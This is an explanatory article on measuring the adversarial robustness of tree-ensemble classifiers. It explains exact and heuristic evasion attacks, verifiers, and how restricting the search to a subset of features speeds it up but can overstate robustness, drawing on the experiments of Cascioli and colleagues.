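# How Restricting an Adversarial Attack to a Subset of Features Overestimates Robustness

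## What a robustness score measures and why an attack can only overstate it

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model err. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank's loan-approval model that reverses its decision when one month of work seniority is added to an applicant's record. Ordinary test accuracy does not measure this weakness. A model can be right about 99% of its test cases, the figure used in the slides for the paper's talk, and still refuse an applicant whom it would accept after an imperceptible edit.

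The edited record is an *adversarial example*, an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the model classifies differently. The farther the nearest adversarial example is from the original input, the more robust the model. A robustness score therefore comes from a search, which is often slow. Restricting the search to some of the input's features can speed it up, but the nearest adversarial example may require changing other features. The search then returns a more distant example or none at all, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

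### Measuring distance

A *feature* is one of the numbers that describe an input, here seniority, income, age and debt. A *perturbation* is the list of changes, one per feature, that turns one input into another. Suppose the bank rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, and an attack raises seniority by 0.3, lowers debt by 0.4 and leaves income and age unchanged. The perturbation is then (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4). Its size depends on the *norm*, the rule that turns this list into a single number.

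| Norm | Rule | Size of (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features that change | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | largest absolute change | 0.4 |

The choice of norm affects which changes an attack finds, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph explain in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). Minimising l0 favours a few changes of any size, while minimising l-infinity favours small changes spread over many features. Under l-infinity, once one feature has moved by 0.4, every other feature can move by up to 0.4 without adding to the distance. If all the features are yes/no values, the l-infinity norm is useless because every change has size 1.

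The *minimal distance* of an input x is its distance to the nearest adversarial example. Writing f for the model,

r(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all permitted x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

"Permitted" refers to the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the average of this minimum distance over inputs as one common definition of robustness, and adds that computing such worst cases exactly is usually intractable. Evaluators therefore report *empirical robustness*, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they found, over a test set.

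*Adversarial accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attack may move each one up to a given distance. The *robustness curve* plots this share against the allowed distance. For a test set of n correctly classified inputs, the area under the curve is the average of the smallest distances at which the attack causes a misclassification, because each input adds a strip of height 1/n whose length is that input's smallest distance.

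A single point on the curve can mislead because two models' curves can cross, making one model more robust at some distances and less robust at others. For this reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend using the whole curve in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they moved away from a benchmark's customary l2 distance on small colour images, 17 defended classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

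### Why the error has one direction

Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.07. The minimal distance is then at most 0.07, which anyone can confirm by running the model on the example. The attack may have missed a nearer example, in which case 0.07 overstates the minimal distance. If the attack finds nothing within 0.07, an adversarial example may still exist in that range unless the search was exhaustive.

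An invented test set of five loan applications shows how an attack's misses affect the robustness scores. The last column gives the results of an attack that misses the nearest adversarial example for two of the applications.

| | True minimal distance | Distance the weaker attack finds |
|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Application 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Application 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
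| Application 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Application 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Average distance | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.05 | 60% | 80% |
| Attack success rate at 0.05 | 40% | 20% |

Distances and adversarial accuracy come out too high, and the attack's success rate comes out too low. The whole empirical curve lies on or above the true one. The two misses affect the scores differently, so an attack can be good enough for one score and poor for another. The miss on application 5 raises the average distance more than the miss on application 2 does, but it doesn't change adversarial accuracy at an allowed distance of 0.05, where application 5 was safe anyway. At 0.10, neither miss changes adversarial accuracy, which is 20% in both columns.

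The argument holds only if the threat model allows the adversarial examples. An attack that returns forbidden inputs can make a model look less robust than it is. The argument also applies only to the inputs tested, since a different sample of applicants could have a higher or lower average robustness.

Attacks on neural networks have long overstated robustness in this way. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) showed in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that the established attacks of the time overestimated l2 robustness, by a large margin for some defended networks. Attacks have improved since, but how far they fall short is still an open question. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, with their own collection on 13 defended image classifiers. Under l2, their collection did at least as well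 on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries to the model, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. They point out that a high score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation doesn't show which.

### Decision trees and their ensembles

Most measurements of attacks restricted to a few features were made on models built from decision trees. A *decision tree* is a flow chart in which each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for instance "seniority below 24 months", and the result determines which branch the input follows. The path ends at a *leaf*, which holds a number. A *tree ensemble* adds up the leaf values from many trees and bases its decision on whether the total is above or below a cut-off, usually zero.

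The two most common kinds of tree ensemble are *boosted trees* and *random forests*. Boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones; XGBoost is a widely used implementation. A random forest trains its trees separately on random resamples of the data and averages their outputs.

A simple loan model might have only two trees. The first contributes −0.5 for applicants with under 24 months of seniority and +0.3 for everyone else. The second contributes −0.2 for monthly incomes below 3,000 and +0.4 for the rest. An applicant with 23 months of seniority and an income of 2,900 scores −0.7, so the model refuses the loan. One more month of seniority would raise the score to +0.1, and the model would approve it.

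The model's output stays constant between thresholds, then jumps at the next one. For example, incomes of 1,000 and 2,999 produce the same output. Attacks that follow the slope of the output, as many attacks on neural networks do, fail here because the slope is zero almost everywhere.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Its XGBoost model recognises phishing addresses with an accuracy of 0.981 when it is not attacked. The paper averages the model's accuracy under attack over allowed l-infinity distances from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes by changing features slightly, the average was 0.980, which makes the model look almost immune. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, it was 0.362. Giving ZOO ten times as many refinement steps did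 not lower its average. Even 0.362 is only an upper bound, since a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

### Exact attacks, heuristic attacks and verifiers

An *exact attack* returns the true minimal distance if it runs to completion. The usual one for tree ensembles, from Kantchelian and colleagues, rewrites the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold comparison becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and another variable for each leaf marks whether it is active. Constraints keep these variables consistent, so that an applicant with under 12 months of seniority also has under 24, and exactly one leaf per tree is active. A further constraint forces the total to the other side of the cut-off. A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance.

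A *heuristic attack* finds valid adversarial examples but doesn't guarantee that they are the nearest ones. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, start from any adversarial example and move it towards the original input by changing the active leaf of one tree at a time, until no such step brings it closer. On a boosted model of handwritten digits with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, their attack took 0.237 seconds per input, compared with 375 seconds for the exact attack, and found l-infinity distances 2.07 times the optimum. Three other heuristics returned distances about 4, 8 and 14 times the optimum on the same model, so relying on the last of these would overstate the model's robustness by a factor of about 14.

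Heuristics have become faster since 2020. Cascioli and colleagues found that, on XGBoost models, a search called veritas ran 25 to 60 times as fast as Zhang's attack, with the same success rate. But in their experiments veritas searches for the most confident error within a fixed distance of the input, so the adversarial examples it finds may be much farther away than the nearest one.

A *verifier* proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance, which gives a lower bound on the minimal distance. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes an upper bound on how far the trees' combined output could shift within a given distance, ignoring some of the conflicts between trees. If a shift of that size would not change the decision, the input is safe at that distance. Taking more conflicts into account, level by level, tightens the bound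 until it is exact. Veritas, introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), can be used as a verifier or as an attack. It maintains upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's output throughout the search, and converges on the optimum given enough time and memory. A verifier that stops early can only understate robustness, so using one alongside an attack gives both a lower and an upper bound on the true value.

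Many of these tools settle a yes/no question, whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes this as potentially much easier than finding the minimum. Repeating it at distances chosen by halving the remaining interval recovers the minimum to any precision. The search can end in three ways:

- it finds an adversarial example (SAT, in the solvers' vocabulary);
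- it proves that none exists (UNSAT);
- it runs out of time (TIMEOUT).

When a heuristic attack finds no adversarial example, the result is inconclusive, like a timeout, whatever the attack outputs. Counting such inputs as robust raises adversarial accuracy.

All three outcomes occur in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), which tests detectors for malicious network traffic. Zaro ran an exact search on two tree ensembles, under a threat model that lets the attacker alter 42 features. Across all runs, the solver found 55 evasions, left 49 cases undecided and proved the rest safe. For the random forest at the largest distance tested, the detection rate under attack therefore lies between 98.8% and 99.3%. Zaro's heuristic search had given 99.3%. The exact search showed that this figure overstated robustness by at most about 0.5 percentage points, which the heuristic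 search alone could not have shown.

### Why exact search is hard

For a single tree, the nearest adversarial example is easy to find by measuring the distance from the input to the region for each leaf with the opposite decision, then choosing the closest region. Zhang and colleagues note that fast exact methods also exist for boosted ensembles whose trees make only one comparison each.

Deeper trees are harder to search because their leaves can be combined in so many ways. An input activates one leaf in every tree, and the search has to find a set of leaves whose total flips the prediction. Fifty trees with 64 leaves each allow about 10⁹⁰ sets. Most are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions, such as seniority under 12 months and seniority over 24, but we don't know in advance which sets are possible.

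Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on every ensemble unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of m clauses such as "A or not B or C". They turn each clause into a small tree that tests its three variables. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf worth −m, and all other leaves are worth +1. The total is m if every clause holds, and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any clause fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore means solving the 3-SAT problem. So finding an input that gets the other decision, even at any distance, is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

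This describes the worst case, and some ensembles produced by ordinary training are easier. Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact attack on 10,000 inputs for each of ten datasets. With XGBoost models of 50 trees, the attack took 9.9 minutes on the easiest dataset. On the hardest, it reached a six-hour limit with 43% of the inputs still unprocessed. For one random forest, 64% were left unprocessed.

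### Restricting the search

An evaluator needs one such search for every test input, and hardening a model by training it on adversarial examples can take far more. Kantchelian and colleagues used a fast approximate method to generate over 11 million examples for that purpose. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to simplify the search, and the adversarial examples suggest where to do so. On the two datasets for which Cascioli and colleagues plot the counts, the attacks repeatedly changed the same few features, with fewer than 10% of the features changing in more than 5% of the adversarial examples.

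A *full search* may change every feature that the threat model allows. A *restricted search* saves time by changing only a chosen subset, the *free features*, and leaving the rest, the *fixed features*, at their original values. The threat model already accounts for features that a real attacker cannot change. In a tree ensemble, fixing a feature determines the result of every comparison that involves it, so the search can skip whole branches. Cascioli and colleagues measured an average ninefold speed-up across their experiments.

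A restricted attack can overestimate robustness because it minimizes over fewer adversarial examples. Let s(x) be the distance to the nearest adversarial example that changes only free features. The full search also considers every such example, so s(x) ≥ r(x), even when the attack is exact. Under a restriction, an exact attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimal distance, and its proof that no adversarial example exists covers only changes to the free features. In the two-tree loan model with seniority fixed and income free, raising the income past 3,000 lifts the total from −0.7 to −0.1, which is still a refusal, and no income gives a higher total. The restricted search correctly proves that no change of income wins approval, even though one more month of seniority would.

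## How fixing features shrinks the search in a tree ensemble

Cascioli and colleagues use a *pruned search*. For each input, they delete every branch of the ensemble that the fixed features make unreachable, then run an existing attack on what remains. They tried this with veritas and with the exact attack from Kantchelian and colleagues.

A small ensemble shows what each attack has to search. The first tree, with leaves a, b and c, is an illustration from Cascioli and colleagues. The second tree, with leaves d and e, is invented, and so are all the values.

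| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | height below 200 | −1.0 |
| b | height 200 or more, age below 50 | +2.0 |
| c | height 200 or more, age 50 or more | −0.2 |
| d | age below 40 | +0.5 |
| e | age 40 or more | −0.3 |

The decision is "yes" if the total is above zero. A person who is 195 cm tall and 55 years old reaches leaves a and e, which total −1.3, so the decision is "no". Suppose an attack may change each feature by less than 20, where one centimetre and one year each count as 1 and both features stay whole numbers.

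### The exact attack

In Kantchelian and colleagues' program, the example has three *predicate variables*: H for "height below 200", A50 for "age below 50" and A40 for "age below 40". Each is 1 when its comparison is true, and trees that use the same comparison share one variable. The program also has a *leaf variable* for each leaf, a to e, and a *bound variable*, z, which stands for the l-infinity distance.

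The constraints tie these variables together:

- A40 ≤ A50, because anyone under 40 is also under 50. A feature with K thresholds needs K − 1 inequalities of this kind.
- a + b + c = 1 and d + e = 1, so that each tree has exactly one active leaf.
- a = H = 1 − (b + c) for the comparison at the top of the first tree, and d = A40 = 1 − e for the second tree.
- b ≤ A50 ≤ 1 − c for the age comparison lower down in the first tree. Inequalities are enough here, since an input that goes to leaf a never gets to this comparison.
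- −a + 2b − 0.2c + 0.5d − 0.3e ≥ 0, which forces the decision to change.
- 5(1 − H) ≤ z and 6·A50 + 10·A40 ≤ z, which measure the distance.

The last two work because the output changes only at thresholds, so moving a feature further than the near edge of an interval never helps. Height either stays at 195 cm or rises 5 cm to 200 cm. Age stays at 55, falls 6 years to 49, or falls 16 years to 39. The solver minimises z and finds H = 0, A50 = 1 and A40 = 0. The nearest adversarial example is therefore a person of 200 cm and 49 years, with a total of +1.7 and a distance of 6.

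A solver for such programs works by branching, which means it sets one variable to 0 and then to 1, calculates the best distance still possible in each case, and abandons any case that cannot beat its best solution so far. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, since the constraints force them to 0 or 1 anyway. That leaves only the predicate variables to branch on, but a large ensemble has thousands of them. On a boosted model of 1,000 trees that they had hardened against attack, the solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine.

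Zaro used the program in 2026 for the exact search on traffic detectors, with added constraints that keep the minimum, mean and maximum of a measurement in the right order.

### Veritas

Veritas searches a graph that has one node for each leaf. A line joins two leaves from different trees if some input can reach both. In the example, no line joins c and d, since nobody is both over 50 and under 40. If a set contains one leaf from each tree and every pair in it is joined, then some input reaches all of those leaves. This is true because each leaf covers a box, with one interval per feature, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* proves that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a region.

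Veritas searches for the most confident error here, so it maximises the total to turn a "no" into a "yes". It builds up a set of leaves one tree at a time and scores each partial set by adding the values so far to the highest value among the still-compatible leaves of each remaining tree. This score is never lower than the total of any complete set that the partial set can lead to, so if the search always extends the partial set with the highest score, the first complete set it reaches is the best one.

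In the example, leaf a scores −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5 and leaf b scores 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Leaf c scores −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, because d is incompatible with it. Veritas extends b, adds d and stops at +2.5. Its adversarial example is a person of 200 cm and 39 years, at a distance of 16. The exact attack found one at a distance of 6 because it allows a less confident error.

Proving that a set is the best can take a long time in a large ensemble. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* avoids this delay by multiplying the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor below 1. The search then favours nearly complete sets and reaches a full one sooner. If the total of that set has the opposite sign, it already gives a valid adversarial example. The algorithm then raises the factor step by step to look for better examples.

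### Pruning the trees

The evaluator first chooses which features stay free, using a few hundred trial attacks. The pruned search then goes through the same steps for each input:

1. Read off the input's values for the fixed features.
2. At every comparison that tests a fixed feature, work out which branch the input takes.
3. Delete the comparison and the other branch, and connect the parent directly to the child that remains.
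4. Run the attack on the smaller ensemble.

Suppose age is fixed at 55. In the first tree, "age below 50" is false, so the comparison and leaf b disappear, and c moves directly under "height below 200". The second tree loses its only comparison and becomes the constant −0.3.

| | Full ensemble | Age fixed at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3 | 1 |
| Leaves | 5 | 3 |
| Sets of leaves that some input reaches | 5 | 2 |

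Deleting a comparison or leaf removes its variable and constraints from the exact attack's program, and deleting a leaf also removes it from veritas's graph. Fixing a feature narrows its interval from 20 on either side of the original value to that value alone. Because veritas already discards leaves beyond the permitted distance before it starts, fixing features helps it only by removing leaves that were within that distance but required a change to a fixed feature.

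The pruned ensemble depends on the input, even when the list of fixed features stays the same. For someone aged 45, "age below 50" is true, so pruning would keep b and remove c. The evaluator has to prune again for every input, but this takes only one pass through the trees.

### What a result on the pruned ensemble proves

An adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also fools the full one. Suppose an input x′ has the same fixed features as the original input x. At a comparison on a free feature, x′ takes the same branch in both ensembles. At a comparison on a fixed feature, x′ takes the same branch as x in the full tree, and pruning kept that branch. So x′ reaches the same leaf in both versions of every tree, and the two ensembles give it the same total.

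The original input x meets the condition too. If the pruned ensemble f_pruned gives x and x′ different decisions, then

f_full(x′) = f_pruned(x′) ≠ f_pruned(x) = f_full(x).

Pruning also leaves the distance between x and x′ unchanged, because it alters only the trees. The evaluator can use the example without correction.

The proof doesn't cover inputs with a different age. With age fixed at 55, the only possible totals are −1.3 and −0.5, so the pruned search correctly reports that no height leads to a "yes". The full search finds a "yes" at 200 cm and 49 years. Raising the height alone gives −0.5 and lowering the age alone gives −1.3, so this example needs both changes.

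Cascioli and colleagues call it a *false negative* when the pruned search reports that no adversarial example exists but the full search finds one. They also test a *mixed search*, which runs the full search whenever the pruned search finds none.

A pruned search can also time out, which doesn't count as a false negative. On random forests for higgs, a particle physics dataset, the exact attack had a false negative rate of 7.1%, but the pruned search found an adversarial example for only 73.0% of the inputs that had one. About a fifth of the pruned searches timed out. The false negative rate alone can therefore overstate how thorough a pruned search was.

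### The experiments

In 2024, Cascioli and colleagues measured the speed-up on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, all converted to two-class problems. They split each dataset into five parts and used each part once as the test set, training on the other four and attacking 10,000 inputs from the test set. The permitted l-infinity distance ranged from 0.04 to 0.5, depending on the dataset and the model.

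The experiments used three types of ensemble: XGBoost models, random forests and GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to resist attacks. Each ensemble had 50 trees, with a depth of 4 to 6 for XGBoost and 10 for both kinds of forest. The exact attack was so slow on forests that it was run on versions with only 25 trees, so its forest results come from smaller models than the veritas results do.

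The full search had a time limit of one minute per input. The limit for the pruned search was 1 second with the exact attack and 0.1 seconds with veritas. Each run of 10,000 inputs also had a limit of six hours, which the full search reached for seven of the 60 combinations of dataset, ensemble type and attack. On average, 17% of the features were free.

The pruned search was faster in all 60 combinations, by a factor of 1.4 to 36.2 and about 9 on average. Cascioli and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 in an earlier version of the paper. The averages in this table come from the published results for each dataset.

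| Ensemble | Attack | Range of speed-ups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | exact | 2.3 to 10.9 | 5.0 |
| XGBoost | veritas | 1.4 to 15.6 | 4.3 |
| Random forest | exact | 3.0 to 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Random forest | veritas | 3.2 to 33.5 | 11.4 |
| GROOT forest | exact | 3.6 to 11.7 | 6.8 |
| GROOT forest | veritas | 1.7 to 36.2 | 16.0 |

A few very large speed-ups raise the overall average; the median of the 60 is 5.7. All nine speed-ups above 15 came from veritas, and some of these are unstable. On GROOT forests for the miniboone dataset, for example, the full search took 2.6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 minutes across the five repetitions. A few hard inputs or one hard model can account for much of such a speed-up.

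The smallest and largest speed-ups both came from fmnist, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With veritas on XGBoost, pruning cut the time for 10,000 inputs from 43.6 to 31.9 seconds. On GROOT forests, it cut the time from 32.2 minutes to 53.4 seconds. The pruned searches took similar times, so the speed-ups differ almost entirely because the full search was much harder on GROOT forests. Fixing features saves little time when the full search already takes only a few milliseconds per input.

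Forests were harder to attack than XGBoost models in most of these runs, and Cascioli and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups on forests to this difference.

### How much of the gain comes from pruning

The pruned search had a much shorter time limit than the full search, so some of the speed-up may come from giving up early. Cascioli and colleagues varied this limit for veritas on random forests for fmnist:

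| Time limit per pruned search | Pruned searches that timed out | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 seconds | 24% | 7.9 |
| 0.01 seconds | 12% | 5.8 |
| 0.1 seconds | 4% | 2.8 |
| 1 second | 1% | 1.1 |

With a one-second limit, the pruned search was barely faster than the full one. A few hard inputs took up most of the time, and most of the speed-up came from cutting them off. Veritas also had high timeout rates on forests for some other datasets, such as 15.6% for random forests on vehicle, so the time limit probably accounts for part of those speed-ups too.

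The exact attack on XGBoost gives cleaner evidence because none of its pruned searches timed out on six of the ten datasets. The speed-ups on those six were between 2.3 and 6.9, and must come from the smaller ensembles. A factor of 2 to 7 is therefore a safer estimate of the speed-up from pruning itself on boosted models than the overall average of 9.

### Larger ensembles

The speedup from fixing features grows with the size of the ensemble. Cascioli and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, first with 50 trees of increasing depth and then with 25 to 100 trees of a fixed depth. In both cases, the time for the pruned search rose very slowly, while the time for the full search rose much faster. For veritas on random forests, the full search became far slower between 75 and 100 trees.

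Fixing features removes a larger share of the leaves in deeper trees. Suppose that each comparison has an even chance of testing a free feature. A comparison on a free feature keeps both branches and a comparison on a fixed feature keeps one, so each level multiplies the number of surviving leaves by 1.5 on average, compared with 2 in a full tree. At depth 6, about 11 of 64 leaves survive, a reduction by a factor of about 6. At depth 10, about 58 of 1,024 survive, a reduction by a factor of about 18.

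Adding trees widens the gap further because the trees' leaf counts are multiplied together. With 50 trees of depth 6, pruning would reduce the number of conceivable sets of leaves from about 10⁹⁰ to about 10⁵³. The measured speed-ups are much smaller because both attacks rule out most sets without checking them.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* shows that for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, the time for an exact answer grows at most in proportion to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. Fixing features reduces n, and it also reduces d to the number of free features. If only one feature is free, the second expression is 2Kn, or 6,400 for 50 trees with 64 leaves each. If 5% of the 784 pixels in a digit image are free, d is 39 and the second expression is above 10¹⁰⁰ even after pruning, so only the loss of leaves can explain the faster search.

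This shortcut for a few free features depends on knowing the values of all the others. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) ask whether two inputs can differ only in a chosen set of features and get different decisions. The other features must be equal in both inputs but can take any value, so there is no particular branch to delete. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even when the set contains a single feature and no tree is deeper than 3. With a known input and one free feature, by contrast, trying one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough.

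Solvers are getting better at the harder question of whether changing only certain features can flip the decision for some input. Ahmad and colleagues made theirs about ten times as fast as earlier tools by rewriting the trees as constraints on yes/no variables. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, returned to mixed-integer programming and handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. If a solver proves that no such input exists, a pruned search that leaves only those features free would be pointless.

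### Datasets with few features

Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, or on those with only categorical features, for which the l-infinity norm means little. They don't give figures for either case. Datasets with few features probably gain less because the model uses each feature in many of its comparisons. Their method leaves at most 40% of the features free, which is 8 out of 20. If the fixed features matter to most decisions, the pruned search will often find no adversarial example. Fixing features that hardly matter removes little from the trees, which seldom test them.

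The figure of 25 is only a rule of thumb. Two of the ten datasets in the main experiments had just 33 features, and the pruned search was still 2.7 to 33.5 times as fast on them.

Shrinking the model can also make the search easier. Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025) do this in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, partly because verification time is often exponential in the size of the ensemble. This could help with any number of features, but the proof of validity no longer applies, because a compressed ensemble can give different outputs from the original. An evaluator would have to check each adversarial example on the original model, and a distance measured on the compressed model need not be an upper bound for the original.

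## How the features are chosen and what the statistical test guarantees

A pruned search only helps if adversarial examples for different inputs tend to change the same features. Cascioli and colleagues checked this on mnist, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and on webspam, which has 254 features. They ran the exact attack until they had 10,000 adversarial examples for each dataset, then counted how many examples changed each feature. Under a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples, which is at most 78 features for mnist and 25 for webspam. In the slides for their talk, they put the share at 10–15%, without naming the datasets.

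The hypothesis is that attacks repeatedly change the features tested in unusually sensitive parts of an ensemble, because crossing a threshold there shifts the total a lot.

The counts don't show that the common features are enough. At least 706 of the MNIST pixels are rare, and each can appear in up to 5% of the examples, so the examples could contain as many as 35 rare pixels on average. If an example needs even one of these pixels, a search that fixes that pixel cannot find the example. Another example nearby may use only common pixels, but the evaluator has to run the restricted search to find out.

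### The selection algorithm

With too many free features, pruning removes little from the trees. With too few, the pruned search misses too many adversarial examples. The algorithm therefore starts with a small subset and enlarges it until it passes a test:

1. Attack 100 inputs with the full search and count how often each feature changes.
2. Free the 5% of features with the highest counts and fix the rest.
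3. Run the pruned search on 100 new inputs. Whenever it finds nothing, run the full search on the same input to see whether an adversarial example exists.
4. If there are few enough false negatives, keep this subset and stop.
5. Otherwise update the counts and repeat the test with the top 10%, then 20%, then 30%, using 100 new inputs each time.
6. If the 30% subset fails too, free the top 40% without another test.

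For MNIST, the successive subsets contain about 39, 78, 157, 235 and 314 pixels. The procedure uses at most 500 inputs, and the chosen subset then stays the same for all the others. A larger sample would give better counts and a more precise test, but the evaluator would attack more inputs with a subset that may be unsuitable. Cascioli and colleagues stop at 40% of the features because the full search is more efficient beyond that point.

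Small subsets were often enough. On the covtype dataset, the exact attack on XGBoost models needed only three of the 54 features (5.6%), and its false negative rate was 11.3%. In 17 of 300 runs, the algorithm fell back on the untested 40% subset. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover those runs, because the last subset the algorithm tested had failed.

### How the test works

The *false negative rate* is the share of all inputs that are false negatives. Cascioli and colleagues tolerate a rate of up to 25%. Their test initially assumes that the true rate is above 25%, and a subset passes only if the 100 sampled inputs make that assumption implausible.

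Suppose there are N inputs in total, M of which would be false negatives. If the evaluator draws n of them at random, without drawing any input twice, the number X of false negatives in the sample follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

P(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The numerator counts the samples with exactly x false negatives, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

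The evaluator knows x and wants to infer M. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) describes the standard method, which works out the unsurprising values of x for every possible M. The confidence interval consists of every M for which the observed x is one of those values. Cascioli and colleagues use a one-sided interval, from zero to an upper limit, and the subset passes if that limit is below 25%.

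The target is 90% confidence overall, which allows a 10% chance of wrongly passing a subset. The algorithm can run the test up to four times, and the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the four separate chances. Each test therefore runs at 97.5% confidence, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error per test and keeps the total within 10%.

This determines how many false negatives a subset may have. If the true rate were exactly 25%, a sample of 100 would contain 25 false negatives on average. With thousands of inputs to draw from, the chance of seeing 16 or fewer is about 2.1%, and of seeing 17 or fewer about 3.8%. A subset therefore passes with up to 16 false negatives. Without the correction for four tests, it could pass with up to 19.

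A subset whose true rate is only slightly below 25% will usually fail:

| True false negative rate | Chance of passing one test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 25% | 2% |

This helps to explain why the measured false negative rates were much lower than the guarantee requires. Across the 60 combinations of dataset, ensemble type and attack, the rate was 7.5% on average and 17.1% at most. In the earlier version of the paper, Cascioli and colleagues used a cruder bound that allowed only 15 false negatives in 100. The rates there were lower, with an average of 6.4% and a maximum of 11.8%, but those experiments didn't include GROOT forests, so the stricter test may not be the reason for the difference.

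Rates above 25% were rare on the four datasets where Cascioli and colleagues varied the subset size. They occurred only with very small subsets, such as 5 of the 784 pixels in mnist.

The 25% tolerance is loose, and a stricter one need not reduce the speed-up of the mixed search. Cascioli and colleagues measured this speed-up at four tolerances, using veritas on XGBoost models for miniboone. The middle column below is calculated in the same way as the limit of 16.

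| Tolerated false negative rate | False negatives allowed in 100 | Speed-up of the mixed search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 4 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 16 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 39 | 1.9 |

At a tolerance of 5%, a single false negative is enough to fail a subset, so the algorithm frees many features and prunes less. At 50%, it accepts a subset so small that the mixed search often has to fall back on the full search. Tolerances of 10% and 25% gave the same speed-up, so the evaluator could have chosen 10% and had the stronger guarantee without losing speed. This was only one dataset, though, and on others a tolerance of 10% might require a larger subset.

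### False negatives, timeouts and adversarial accuracy

Cascioli and colleagues calculate the false negative rate as a share of all inputs. Most fields calculate it as a share of the positive cases, which here would be the inputs that have an adversarial example. Each false negative is an input that the evaluator wrongly counts as robust, so a rate of 7.5% raises adversarial accuracy by 7.5 percentage points at the distance tested. The guarantee allows for an increase of almost 25 points, so a model with an adversarial accuracy of 30% could appear to have one of nearly 55%.

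Timeouts can raise it further, although they don't count as false negatives. Both timeouts and false negatives lower the *success rate*, which is the share of attackable inputs for which the pruned search finds an adversarial example. An input is attackable if the full search finds one.

The table shows three of the 60 combinations. The adversarial accuracies are calculated from the published rates, treating every input without an adversarial example as robust.

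| | higgs, XGBoost, exact attack | vehicle, random forest, veritas | roadsafety, GROOT forest, exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 9.8% | 17.1% | 15.2% |
| Pruned searches that timed out | 9.6% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Success rate | 80.4% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Adversarial accuracy, full search | under 1% | under 1% | about 19% |
| Adversarial accuracy, pruned search | 20.0% | 32.8% | 34.3% |

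On higgs, the full search could attack almost every input, but the pruned search made a fifth of them look robust. False negatives account for only half of this error, and timeouts account for nearly all the rest. On roadsafety, the pruned search found no attack for 34.3% of the inputs, but more than half of these were robust at that distance. The false negatives were 15.2% of all inputs and about 19% of the attackable ones.

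The vehicle result is the worst of the 60 on both measures. The success rate averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. In the six combinations with success rates below 81%, between 9.6% and 19.7% of the pruned searches timed out. An evaluator who sees a low success rate should therefore check the time limit before attributing it to the choice of features.

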